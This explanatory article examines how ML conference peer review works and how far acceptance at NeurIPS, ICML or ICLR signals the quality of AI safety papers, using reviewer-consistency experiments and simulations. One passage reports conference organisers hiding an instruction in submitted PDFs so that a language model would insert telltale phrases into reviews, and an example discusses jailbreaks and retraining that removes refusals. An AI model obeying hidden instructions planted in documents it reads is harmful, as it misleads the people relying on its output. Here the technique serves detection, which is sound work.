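# Conference Acceptance as Evidence of AI Safety Research Quality

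## How conference review works and what an acceptance is taken to show

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences, whereas researchers in most other sciences would use journals. The three most prestigious are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each meets once a year and accepts a paper only after other researchers have reviewed it. Some of the papers report AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of unintended goals. Employers, funders and policymakers who cannot assess such a paper themselves often take its acceptance as a sign that it is correct and important. Whether they are right depends first on what the reviewers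 do.

### From submission to decision

Suppose three researchers have written a paper about an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run. The model refuses dangerous requests, but users get around the refusals by disguising their requests. The researchers train the model further on thousands of disguised requests, and the share that get through falls from 40% to 5%. They submit the paper to ICML on 28 January 2026, deadline day.

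Review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers are not told each other's names. A reviewer may still know whose paper it is, because authors may post a preprint (a public version that has had no formal review, usually on the arXiv server) before or during review, and a reviewer who follows the field may already have read it.

Reviewers bid on the submissions they would like to read, and the organisers then assign the papers. In its 2026 instructions, ICML gave reviewers from 12 February to 12 March to write their reviews, and the organisers aimed to give each reviewer five or six submissions. ICML required only research experience equal to a second-year graduate student's and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. Many reviewers take part because they have submitted papers themselves, since ICML obliges most author teams to supply a reviewer. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139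 reviews for 19,525 valid submissions, or about four per paper.

On the ICML form, each reviewer rates the paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality. Soundness covers whether the proofs are correct, the experiments well designed and the claims well supported, and ICML tells reviewers to judge it separately from impact. Significance covers whether the problem is important and whether the paper advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning". That definition does not include reducing harm, though reviewers can still consider it. Each reviewer also gives an overall score from 1 to 6 and a confidence score from 1 to 5. Only reviewers who choose a confidence of 5 state that they carefully checked the mathematics and other details, and those who choose 3, "fairly confident", state that they did not. NeurIPS uses the same confidence scale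 and does not require main-track reviewers to read the supplementary material, where authors can put their code and data (NeurIPS, 2026).

The authors see the reviews in late March. Perhaps one reviewer of the refusal paper objects that it tests too few kinds of disguise. The authors can answer, the reviewer can reply, and the authors can answer once more, each time in at most 5,000 characters. At NeurIPS, authors may report new results at this stage but may not revise the paper. These exchanges do change scores, though not always for good reasons. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) describes reviewers who raised their scores just to end the back-and-forth, then stayed silent or critical when they discussed the paper in private.

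A researcher called the area chair runs that private discussion, weighs the reviews and the authors' answers, then recommends acceptance or rejection and explains why in a "meta-review". ICML wants area chairs to be at least as senior as an assistant professor or the industry equivalent. A senior area chair, who at NeurIPS supervises about ten area chairs, goes through the recommendations with them so that none is much stricter than the others. A paper's reviewers, area chair and senior area chair make up its committee. The program chairs run the whole process and make the final decisions.

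The decision is a judgement, not an average of the scores. NeurIPS allows area chairs to overrule even unanimous reviewers if they justify it as thoroughly as a full review. The conference's chairs report that in 2025 many area chairs argued for papers their reviewers disliked, often successfully, while others found serious faults that the reviewers had missed, which led to high-scoring papers being rejected.

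ICML scheduled its decisions for 30 April, thirteen weeks after the deadline. After decisions, ICML and NeurIPS publish the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names. The reviews of a rejected paper stay private unless its authors release them.

The review process sometimes breaks down, as it did for ICLR 2026. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large subset of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers froze the discussion, reset every score to its value before the authors' responses, and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. They found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions roughly as closely as in earlier years, which gives some reassurance about the programme as a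 whole but less about any single paper.

### Tracks, levels, workshops and journals

"Accepted at NeurIPS" can describe different achievements because the conference is divided into tracks, each with its own criteria and committees. NeurIPS 2025 had a main track, a datasets and benchmarks track, and a position paper track. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page lists the datasets track under a new name, Evaluations & Datasets. A team that has built a test for dangerous capabilities might well choose that track over the main one.

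The difference matters most for position papers, which argue for a view or a course of action. ICML asks reviewers to rate how well such a paper supports its position and tells them not to comment on whether they agree with it. ICML 2026 accepted *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, by S. Ball and P. Hackemann (MCML, 2026), and chose it for a talk. Readers can infer that the committee found the argument well made and worth discussing, but not that the committee thinks safety researchers are equipping censors.

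Accepted papers also come in levels. Most are posters, which authors present beside a printed summary in a large hall. A smaller number are spotlights, which are posters that the organisers single out, and a few are orals, which authors present as talks. An oral is not the same distinction at every conference, because the share of accepted papers given one varies. For the main track of NeurIPS 2025, *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*, by the forum user root (2025), lists 4,525 posters, 688 spotlights and 77 orals, which add up to the official total of 5,290. (The fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) has 87 orals, possibly because it covers all three tracks.) On the forum's figures, orals were about 1.5% of accepted papers. At ICLR 2026 they were about 4%, since ICLR (2026) reports 224 orals among 5,357 accepted papers. Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics*, a third-party tally, shows no spotlights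 there.

Workshops, which are one-day meetings on a special topic held alongside the main conference, cause more confusion because the conference selects the workshops but usually not the papers in them. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops out of 454 valid proposals and typically left each to run its own call for papers. The resulting 22% acceptance rate applies to organisers' proposals and does not measure how hard it was to get a paper in. Many workshops are also "non-archival", meaning that a paper shown there does not count as formally published and its authors can still submit it to a main track. A line on a CV such as "NeurIPS 2026 Workshop on X" reflects the judgement of that workshop's organisers.

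The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) takes submissions all year round. It mainly asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of its readers would be interested, rather than asking them to pick the most significant papers from a large batch. TMLR review therefore focuses more on correctness and less on impact than conference review does. The two kinds of acceptance can look alike from outside because conferences invite journal authors to present. NeurIPS (2026) announced 64 TMLR papers for its 2026 meeting, none of which had gone through a NeurIPS committee.

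### What an acceptance rate measures

A conference's acceptance rate depends on which submissions its organisers count, though people often cite a low rate as proof of high standards. ICLR 2026 accepted 5,355 papers, according to its retrospective. That is 27.4% of the 19,525 valid submissions, and it is the rate ICLR quotes. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the organisers turned away 779 more without a full decision ("desk rejection"), for instance because the papers cited publications that do not exist. Of the 13,763 papers that reached an accept-or-reject decision, ICLR accepted 38.9%.

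| Conference and track | Accepted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 5,355 | 19,525 valid submissions | 27.4% |
| ICLR 2026 | 5,355 | 13,763 papers with a decision | 38.9% |
| ICML 2026, main | 6,552 | 24,661 submissions | 26.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025, main | 5,290 | 21,575 valid submissions | 24.5% |
| NeurIPS 2025, position | 40 | 496 papers fully considered | 8.1% |
| NeurIPS 2025, position | 40 | nearly 700 submissions | about 6% |

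The lower ICLR figure, which counts withdrawn papers, is probably the fairer measure of how selective the conference was. Paper Copilot puts the average reviewer score of withdrawn papers at 3.36, against 3.96 for rejected papers and 5.39 for accepted ones, so most withdrawn papers would presumably have been rejected. Leaving them out makes ICLR look more lenient than it was. The higher figure shows only how papers fared if they were not withdrawn.

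The main-track totals from ICML (2026) and from NeurIPS give acceptance rates close to ICLR's lower figure. Comparing them with the 38.9% would wrongly suggest that ICLR was much easier to get into. Spotlight figures can mislead in the same way. An official email quoted in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* described that year's 313 spotlights as the top 2.6% of submissions, but they were also nearly 10% of the 3,260 accepted papers.

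A very low acceptance rate does not necessarily mean stricter review. NeurIPS (2025) accepted only 40 position papers because the organisers wanted to give each one more attention, and they acknowledged rejecting excellent papers that did not suit the discussion they had in mind.

### Why outsiders rely on acceptance, and for what

A good deal of safety research is never submitted to a conference. Researchers post preprints as soon as they finish, AI companies publish technical reports on their own websites, and others write for forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where readers comment publicly. The field now also has a journal, *Alignment*. This variety is bewildering to someone who has to choose among fifty grant applications. A conference acceptance is free and easy to look up, comes from people with some technical training and no stake in the application, and lets a non-specialist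 compare a paper on cryptography with one on neural networks. These are sensible reasons to use it, even though NeurIPS's own experiments found that two committees judging the same papers disagreed a great deal.

The phrase "a good paper" conflates three properties. The first is whether other reviewers would agree with the decision. The second is correctness, or whether the paper's proofs, experiments and stated conclusions hold. The third is importance, or how much the result, if correct, helps to reduce harm from AI.

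The refusal paper shows that a paper can be accepted and correct yet do little about the danger it is meant to address. Suppose that ICML accepts it, that five other committees would have accepted it too, and that an independent team repeats the experiment and gets the same fall from 40% to 5%. The danger described in its introduction is a capable and determined person who uses the model for help with a biological weapon. Judging the paper against that danger requires a threat model, which is a statement of who or what could cause harm, with what abilities and by what route. This person can download the model, as anyone can, so he has no need to disguise his requests. He can retrain it for a few hours on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. This removes the paper's defence along with the model's other refusals, so the paper offers almost no protection against him.

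This can happen without any reviewer making a mistake. The method is new, the experiments are sound, and other researchers will build on it, which is what ICML means by significance. The defence still stops casual users who would never retrain a model, but that is a different threat model and a smaller claim than the one in the introduction.

We can use two terms to say how much an acceptance should count as evidence of any of these properties. The base rate is the share of all papers in the relevant pool, accepted or not, that have the property. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the decision is for a paper with the property than for one without it.

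In a hypothetical pool of 50 submitted safety papers, 30 are correct and 20 contain an error that undermines the main result, so the base rate of correctness is 60%. If committees accept 12 of the correct papers and 4 of the flawed ones, a correct paper has a 40% chance of acceptance and a flawed one has a 20% chance, so the likelihood ratio of an acceptance is 2. Of the 16 accepted papers, 12 are correct, so a reader who learns that a paper was accepted should raise their estimate that it is correct from 60% to 75%. Of the 34 rejected papers, 18 (53%) are correct.

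Perhaps only 10 of the same 50 papers are important, in the sense that they would help to reduce harm, and committees accept 4 of those 10 and 12 of the other 40. The likelihood ratio is then 40% divided by 30%, or about 1.3, and an acceptance raises the reader's estimate of the chance that a paper is important from 20% to 25%.

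## How often a second committee would reach the same decision

A conference can measure how repeatable its decisions are by sending the same papers to two committees, neither of which knows about the other, and checking how often their decisions match. NeurIPS has run this test twice, in 2014 and 2021. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### The NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021

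*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as program chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random to be reviewed by two committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random and the area chairs by hand, so that each committee had the expertise it needed. Each chosen paper received two separate sets of reviews, its authors responded to both, and the conference accepted the paper if either committee did. Four papers dropped out. Of the remaining 166, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%.

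That figure seems low because it counts all 166 papers, most of which both committees rejected. They disagreed more often about the papers that were accepted. One committee accepted 43 papers, and the other rejected 21 of them. The second committee accepted 44, and the first rejected 22 of them. Eric Price, a computer scientist who attended the conference, drew attention to this in a blog post that December. He wrote that 57% of accepted papers were rejected by the other committee, but he used the conference's target acceptance rate. The actual counts give 49%.

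Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) ran a larger version of the experiment as program chairs of NeurIPS 2021, reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They chose a tenth of the submissions at random, gave each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split them at random between two copies of the paper. A different senior area chair oversaw each copy. Submitting authors knew about the experiment and had instructions to answer each set of reviews independently, but the committees did not know about it. When the first reviews went out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under consideration.

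| NeurIPS 2021 | Committee B accepted | Committee B did not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepted | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| Committee A did not accept | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

Of the 580 papers that neither committee accepted, the authors withdrew 118 after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (107 + 96), or 23.0% of the total. Together they issued 401 acceptances, and for 203 of these (50.6%) the other committee rejected the paper.

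Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of submissions at random would disagree on 35.1% of all submissions (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), and each would reject 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. On both measures, the real committees were somewhat closer to chance than to full agreement.

Rejections were more repeatable than acceptances. A paper that one committee did not accept had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. The chance was 22.7% for the average paper and 49.4% for a paper that the first committee had accepted. The 14.9% figure counts withdrawn papers as rejected by both committees, and excluding them raises it to 18.0%.

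The two experiments are easy to misquote because 50.6% appears in both with opposite meanings. In 2014 it is the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted (44 of 87), while in 2021 it is the share that the other committee rejected.

The results show no sign that NeurIPS review became more arbitrary between 2014 and 2021, although many researchers believed it had because submissions grew more than fivefold. But the 2014 experiment included only 166 papers, so the true rate of disagreement that year could have been anywhere from about 19% to 33%, and the comparison would not have detected a moderate change in either direction.

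Price offers a rule of thumb that fits both experiments: committees reliably reject about half of all submissions and accept each of the rest with an even chance. Two such committees would each accept 25% of papers, disagree on 25%, and reject half of each other's acceptances. Price points out that this cannot be quite right, because some very good papers must have better than even odds. The 2014 counts would also fit a conference in which 6% of papers are certain to be accepted, 25% are certain to be rejected, and the rest are decided at random. The experiments therefore give an average over accepted papers and do not show whether a particular paper, such as the refusal paper, got in comfortably or by luck.

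### Why the committees differed

Many of the disagreements were about papers near the cutoff. In 2021, area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might move up or down a level. If we count the committees as agreeing when one rejected a paper and the other accepted it as a poster that could be "bumped down", and do the same for rejections that could be bumped up to a poster, disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. Unanimous support from a paper's reviewers is therefore some reassurance, but not a guarantee, that other reviewers would also have wanted to accept it.

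Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed the area chairs and senior area chairs of the 203 disputed papers the other committee's reviews and asked them what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the respondent conceded that the other committee had been right. The written comments described some real differences over how valuable a contribution was or how serious a limitation was. They also described cases where one committee found an important problem the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work.

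These percentages are uncertain because the chairs received answers about only 99 of the 203 papers, and heard from both committees about only 18. The people who answered may have been more diligent than those who did not, and they were judging their own decisions. Calling a paper borderline was also a comfortable explanation, because it implied that nobody had made a mistake. The survey does show that missed errors caused some of the disagreements, but not how many.

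Some authors worked harder on their replies to whichever committee seemed more favourable, and some told the organisers so. This could have inflated the disagreement between committees. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the reviews with the higher average score. Only two of those 50 were accepted, so ignoring one set of reviews entirely can explain very few of the 203 disagreements. Less extreme differences in effort may have had a larger effect. Uneven effort is also one possible reason that committees accepted an average of 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of papers outside the experiment.

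### Spotlights and orals

In 2021, the two committees agreed least about the very best papers. One committee chose 29 papers as orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. On average, 88.8% of one committee's choices did not get the same distinction from the other. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the comparison for several cutoffs, using the area chairs' notes on which papers could move up or down.

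| Papers that count as accepted | Share of submissions | Other committee disagreed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Without posters that could be bumped down | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| The actual recommendations | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| With rejections that could be bumped up | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Disagreement increased partly because two committees are less likely to choose the same papers by chance when the list is shorter. But the committees also lost most of their advantage over chance. They disagreed about 35% less than random committees would have on the actual recommendations, but only 8% less when only orals and spotlights counted as accepted. Accepting more papers than NeurIPS did would not have raised their advantage above 35%.

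A likely reason is that each score combines a judgement other reviewers would share with one peculiar to the reviewer. Few papers are much better than the rest, so a paper that reaches the very top has usually had generous reviewers as well as merit, and a second committee will be generous to different papers. Taste also matters more at this level, because the chairs who pick orals and spotlights consider whether a talk would interest a broad audience, which they cannot determine from reviewers' scores alone.

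The full counts show that, in this small sample, a spotlight on a CV was no safer from rejection by the other committee than a poster. The two committees made 48 spotlight recommendations between them, and in 26 of those cases (54%) the other committee rejected the paper. For posters the figure was 51%. All six papers recommended for oral presentation were accepted as posters by the other committee, but six cases are too few to support a conclusion.

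### Estimating repeatability from published scores

No conference appears to have run a full two-committee test since 2021. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, mention only one besides the two at NeurIPS, on a single track of a 2018 algorithms conference. The 2026 reviewing experiment at NeurIPS compares reviews written with and without a language model's help, not the decisions of two committees. The extra work is one obstacle, since the 2021 test increased the whole programme committee's workload by about 10%. The 2021 results also do not separate safety papers from the rest, so there is no direct measurement for them.

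Researchers have instead tried to infer repeatability from ordinary review scores. The closer the scores for the same paper are to each other, compared with scores for different papers, the more likely a second committee would be to agree with the first. Price described this idea in 2014 and credited it to a colleague, Jacob Abernethy.

Cortes and Lawrence applied a version of it to the roughly 6,000 scores from NeurIPS 2014. They treated each score as a sum of three parts:

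score = f + b + e

Here f is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, b is how generous or harsh the reviewer is in general, and e is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. About half of the variation in scores, after correcting for how generous or harsh each reviewer was, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

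Cortes and Lawrence call f the paper's objective quality. "Reviewer-shared quality" is a safer name, because f is only the average score a paper would get from very many independent reviewers. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose papers by counting the references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. All the estimates below have the same limit, because they measure agreement and not whether the reviewers were right.

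### Is repeatability falling?

ICLR publishes scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so researchers usually look there for a trend. Two recent studies seem to disagree.

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used the final scores of about 36,000 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Huang first estimated that differences between papers accounted for 38% to 58% of the variation in each year's scores, and reviewers for the rest, after allowing for changes in the rating scale. Huang then used past decisions to estimate a paper's chance of acceptance from the average and spread of its scores. Finally, Huang simulated two new committees for every paper, drew scores for each, and counted how often their decisions differed. With the number of reviewers that ICLR typically used each year, the two committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers.

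Huang found no robust trend in disagreement between committees. It rose by an average of 0.25 percentage points a year, which could easily be chance. But in 2021 ICLR went from about three reviews per paper to about four, which reduces disagreement. With two reviewers per committee in every year, the rise is 0.62 points a year, which is unlikely to be chance. About two-thirds of this rise disappears when withdrawn papers are included. Withdrawals grew from none in the 2017 data to a quarter of submissions in 2025, and they were mostly weak papers that any two committees would have rejected. Excluding them leaves a larger share of close calls, which raises disagreement even if reviewers are as reliable as before.

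Huang calculates that nine yearly figures are likely to reveal a trend only if it is at least 0.6 or 0.7 points a year, so a slower decline could have gone undetected.

The method also makes committees look more consistent than they are. In the 2021 experiment, the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the 764 papers that were not withdrawn. Huang's model of ICLR 2021, set to the same acceptance rate, gives 21.9% with four reviewers per committee, which is probably how many NeurIPS used. With three reviewers it gives 24.0%, and chance could explain the remaining gap. One possible cause of the underestimate is that the model uses final scores. Reviewers have read each other's opinions by then, and any resulting agreement is counted as a property of the paper. Another possible cause is that the model leaves out the area chair's unpredictability. When Huang added some, the four-reviewer figure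 rose to 25.7%.

Arbuzov and colleagues looked at the scores reviewers gave before the discussion, or as near to that point as the public records allow. In their simpler model, each paper has a quality s, and each review score is s plus a random error, rounded to one of the few ratings on the form. They estimated the size of the error for each year from 2023 to 2027 and simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average rating, breaking ties at random. They then reran the simulation with new reviewers.

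| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two reviews of a paper | Accepted papers that a rerun accepts again | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56.4% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 54.3% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 53.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52.4% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47.0% | 25% |

Choosing at random would return 32% of the list. "Top-tenth" papers are those in the top 10% by the quality that reviewers agree on. The correlations are the model's estimates before rounding.

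The cause was that different papers received more similar ratings, not that reviewers of the same paper disagreed more. From 2023 to 2025, while the rating form stayed the same, the variance between papers fell by about a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. The variance among one paper's ratings fell by only about a tenth, from 2.27 to 2.05. Clear acceptances (a rating of 8) became rarer, and more papers clustered around the cutoff, where an ordinary difference of opinion decides the outcome. Either the new submissions were more alike or reviewers had grown reluctant to give high marks, but the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

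The limited evidence available points away from careless reviewing as another explanation. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured how substantial, specific and usable the text of reviews was at ICLR, NeurIPS and a reviewing service for language research. They found no consistent decline in the typical review.

The sharp drop in 2027 comes mostly from ICLR's new review format. ICLR replaced its six-level scale with four levels, and papers averaged 3.1 reviews when the data were collected on 6 November 2026, down from 3.9 the year before. With three reviews on four levels, about a fifth of the simulated papers tied exactly at the cutoff. Noisier reviews alone would have lowered the rerun figure by less than a point. If more reviews arrived after 6 November, the true drop will be smaller.

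### Why both findings can hold

The two studies describe different stages of review, but Arbuzov and colleagues also analysed final ratings and, like Huang, found no trend. Their estimates of the noise in final ratings for 2023 to 2025 are almost identical to Huang's. So first-round ratings have become less useful for telling papers apart, while ratings after discussion seem to have changed little.

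At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 before the authors' replies and the discussion to 0.33 afterwards, excluding withdrawn papers. Reviewers raised 30% of the ratings and lowered only 1.5%, and those whose initial ratings were below their colleagues' were the most likely to raise them. The authors' replies may have corrected misunderstandings, which would make the final scores better evidence than the early ones. If dissenting reviewers instead deferred to their colleagues, the agreement would not extend to a second committee.

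Arbuzov and colleagues used a simulation to test whether agreement could rise without reviewers learning anything new about the papers. They changed ratings in the pattern seen at ICLR, using only the scores. Agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the list of accepted papers got slightly worse, with the share that belonged there by reviewer-shared quality falling from 61.3% to 57.7%. The simulation shows that agreement can rise without learning, but it doesn't show that this happened at ICLR. Reviewers who honestly change their minds will also mostly raise their scores, since authors argue only for their own papers.

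The 2021 experiment offers better evidence, because two real committees discussed the same papers. The correlation between their average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. If discussion mainly uncovered facts about a paper, it should have brought the committees' views closer together. Authors' uneven effort may have pushed the two sets of scores apart and hidden some convergence. Still, the result suggests that much of the agreement a committee reaches in discussion is specific to that committee.

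Huang's flat trend is therefore only weak reassurance, because reviewers' independent agreement can decline without this showing in final scores. The 47% for 2027 describes a conference without replies, discussion or area chairs, so it doesn't forecast decisions at ICLR, which has all three. The best estimate, based on data from 2021, is still that a second committee at a conference like NeurIPS would accept about half of the accepted papers. That share may have fallen since then, but this hasn't been shown.

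### Machine-written reviews and the ICLR leak

Reviewers now use language models widely, often against the rules. Semafor reported that 21% of the reviews at one AI conference in 2025 were probably machine-generated. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of ICML 2026 tried to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They hid an instruction in every submitted PDF telling a model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. This exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, but it could catch only careless reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and copied its answer. ICML deleted the exposed reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

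*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment in which ICML randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to either a ban on language models or a policy that allowed limited help. The choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence. But 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, so the two groups differed less than they would have if everyone had followed the rules. The experiment also did not measure how often two committees would pick the same papers, which a policy could change without changing the acceptance rate.

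Machine-written reviews could raise or lower that figure. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that fully generated reviews give similar ratings to good and bad papers, which would make decisions near the cutoff more random. But language models agree with each other rather well. *APRES* (2026), which presents a system for evaluating and revising papers, had models rate submissions and counted the top quarter as accepted. The models' decisions differed less often than the NeurIPS committees' had.

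Two committees may agree because they share blind spots. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models review 1,404 conference submissions. All eight reviews together missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones. If two committees relied on such models, they might agree more often because they would overlook the same faults. Their decisions would then be more repeatable, but acceptance would be weaker evidence that a paper is correct.

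The leaked names are a further complication for ICLR 2026. According to ICLR, the leak covered more than ten thousand papers, or 45% of the conference. People may have been exploiting the flaw since 11 November 2025, sixteen days before the organisers heard of it, and outsiders offered bribes to several reviewers. Resetting the scores undid any changes reviewers had made, whether under pressure or for good reasons. The new area chairs could still read the discussion up to that point, and the organisers grouped them in threes to consult each other on hard cases.

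Nobody has measured how cutting discussion short affected repeatability. The organisers found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as usual, but this describes how area chairs used the scores, not whether other reviewers would have given similar ones. Shortening discussion may have done little harm if discussion mostly leads dissenting reviewers to agree with the others, but if it often corrects misreadings, more of the ICLR 2026 decisions will rest on a reviewer's uncorrected mistake.

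## Turning a decision into a change of belief

A reader who learns that ICML accepted the refusal paper can work out in four steps how far to change their mind. First, they name the property they care about, such as "a second committee would accept this paper". Second, they choose a base rate for it. Third, they convert that rate to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio of the decision. Fourth, they correct for how the paper reached them, because its authors may have tried several conferences first or may work on a topic where papers get in more easily.

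Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. In the hypothetical pool of 50 safety papers, 60% were correct, so the odds were 60/40, or 1.5, and an acceptance had a likelihood ratio of 2:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1.5 × 2 = 3

Odds of 3 correspond to a chance of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, which is the answer that counting the papers gave.

Each property needs its own ratio. In explaining their submission rules for 2027, the ICLR chairs wrote that reviewers judge a paper's correctness, which is mostly objective, separately from its significance, which is entirely subjective. A single decision combines the two, so it can be good evidence of one and poor evidence of the other. The NeurIPS experiments did not measure either correctness or significance.

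The base rate should come from the narrowest pool of papers large enough to give a stable figure. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author who was qualified to review for the conference. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these papers and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. A paper from such a team therefore has a lower base rate, although ICLR says many of these papers were excellent. Authors' own confidence is a poor substitute for the base rate. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked authors at NeurIPS 2021 to predict their chances of acceptance, the median answer was about 70%, but the conference accepted about 26% of papers.

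### Would a second committee accept it?

In the 2021 experiment, a committee accepted 49.4% of the papers that the other committee accepted, and 14.9% of the papers that the other did not. Dividing these gives the likelihood ratio of an acceptance, and dividing the matching shares of rejections gives the ratio of a rejection:

acceptance: 0.494 / 0.149 = 3.3

rejection: 0.506 / 0.851 = 0.6

For the average paper, which had a 22.7% chance of acceptance, the ratios only reproduce the shares observed in the experiment: 49% after an acceptance and 15% after a rejection. They are useful when a reader starts from a different estimate. For example, someone who thought the refusal paper had a 50% chance of acceptance by any committee should raise that estimate to 77% after an acceptance and lower it to 37% after a rejection.

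The ratio of 3.3 is imprecise enough that "about three" describes it just as well. With 882 papers, sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 2.7 to 4.1. The counts that Cortes and Lawrence report for 2014 give 2.9, and leaving out the papers that authors withdrew in 2021 gives 2.7.

The level of acceptance hardly changes the ratio, which in 2021 was 3.3 for posters and 3.7 for the much smaller number of orals and spotlights.

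A reader can also count the same evidence twice. Under Price's rule of thumb, committees reject half of all papers and decide the rest by coin toss, so an acceptance proves that the paper is in the better half. For a reader who knew nothing about the paper, this raises the chance that a second committee would accept it from 25% to 50%, a likelihood ratio of 3. If a machine-learning professor has already told the reader, correctly, that the paper is in the better half, the chance is 50% both before and after the decision, and the ratio is 1. The full 3.3 applies only when the reader knows nothing except that the paper was submitted, so a reader whose starting estimate already rests on a typical reviewer's opinion should use a smaller number.

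### Is it among the best papers by reviewer-shared quality?

One might expect an acceptance to be better evidence of reviewer-shared quality than of a second committee's decision, because that decision also depends on the second committee's luck. Nobody can observe this quality directly, but the ICLR simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues assign every paper a quality value. In those simulations, the conference accepts exactly 32% of papers, and a paper "belongs" on the accepted list if it is in the top 32% by quality.

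Because the two shares are equal, one published figure is enough to calculate both ratios. In the 2023 simulation, 67.5% of the accepted papers belonged, so the conference also accepted 67.5% of the papers that belonged. The other 32.5% of accepted papers did not belong, and they made up 10.4% of all submissions (0.325 × 0.32). Papers that did not belong made up 68% of all submissions, so such a paper had a 15.3% chance of acceptance (0.104/0.68). The likelihood ratio is therefore 4.4 for an acceptance (0.675/0.153) and 0.38 for a rejection (0.325/0.847). In the 2027 simulation, 58.5% of accepted papers belonged, and the ratios are 3.0 and 0.52.

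| Property | Source of the figures | Acceptance | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second committee would accept it | NeurIPS 2014 | 2.9 | 0.60 |
| A second committee would accept it | NeurIPS 2021 | 3.3 | 0.59 |
| A rerun would accept it | ICLR 2023, simulated | 2.7 | 0.55 |
| A rerun would accept it | ICLR 2027, simulated | 1.9 | 0.71 |
| Top 32% by reviewer-shared quality | ICLR 2023, simulated | 4.4 | 0.38 |
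| Top 32% by reviewer-shared quality | ICLR 2027, simulated | 3.0 | 0.52 |

As expected, within the same simulated conference, an acceptance is stronger evidence that a paper belongs than it is evidence that fresh reviewers would accept it. Comparing the simulated rows with the NeurIPS rows is riskier, because the simulations leave out discussion and accept a larger share of papers.

The simulated conference's selectivity has little effect on the likelihood ratios. If ICLR 2027 accepted 28% of papers, and "belongs" meant the top 28%, the ratios would be 3.2 for an acceptance and 0.54 for a rejection. The fall in the ratio for an acceptance since 2023 is larger. An acceptance in 2023 would have raised a reader's probability that a paper belongs from the 32% base rate to 67.5%, but one in 2027 would raise it to 58.5%.

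### Why a rejection moves belief less

In every row of the table, an acceptance raises the odds by a larger factor than a rejection lowers them. At NeurIPS 2021, an acceptance multiplied the odds by 3.3, while a rejection divided them by about 1.7.

An acceptance is stronger evidence about a paper's quality than a rejection, because acceptance is rare among weak papers while rejection is common among both strong and weak ones. Most papers are rejected, and the committees turned down about half of those that another committee wanted to accept.

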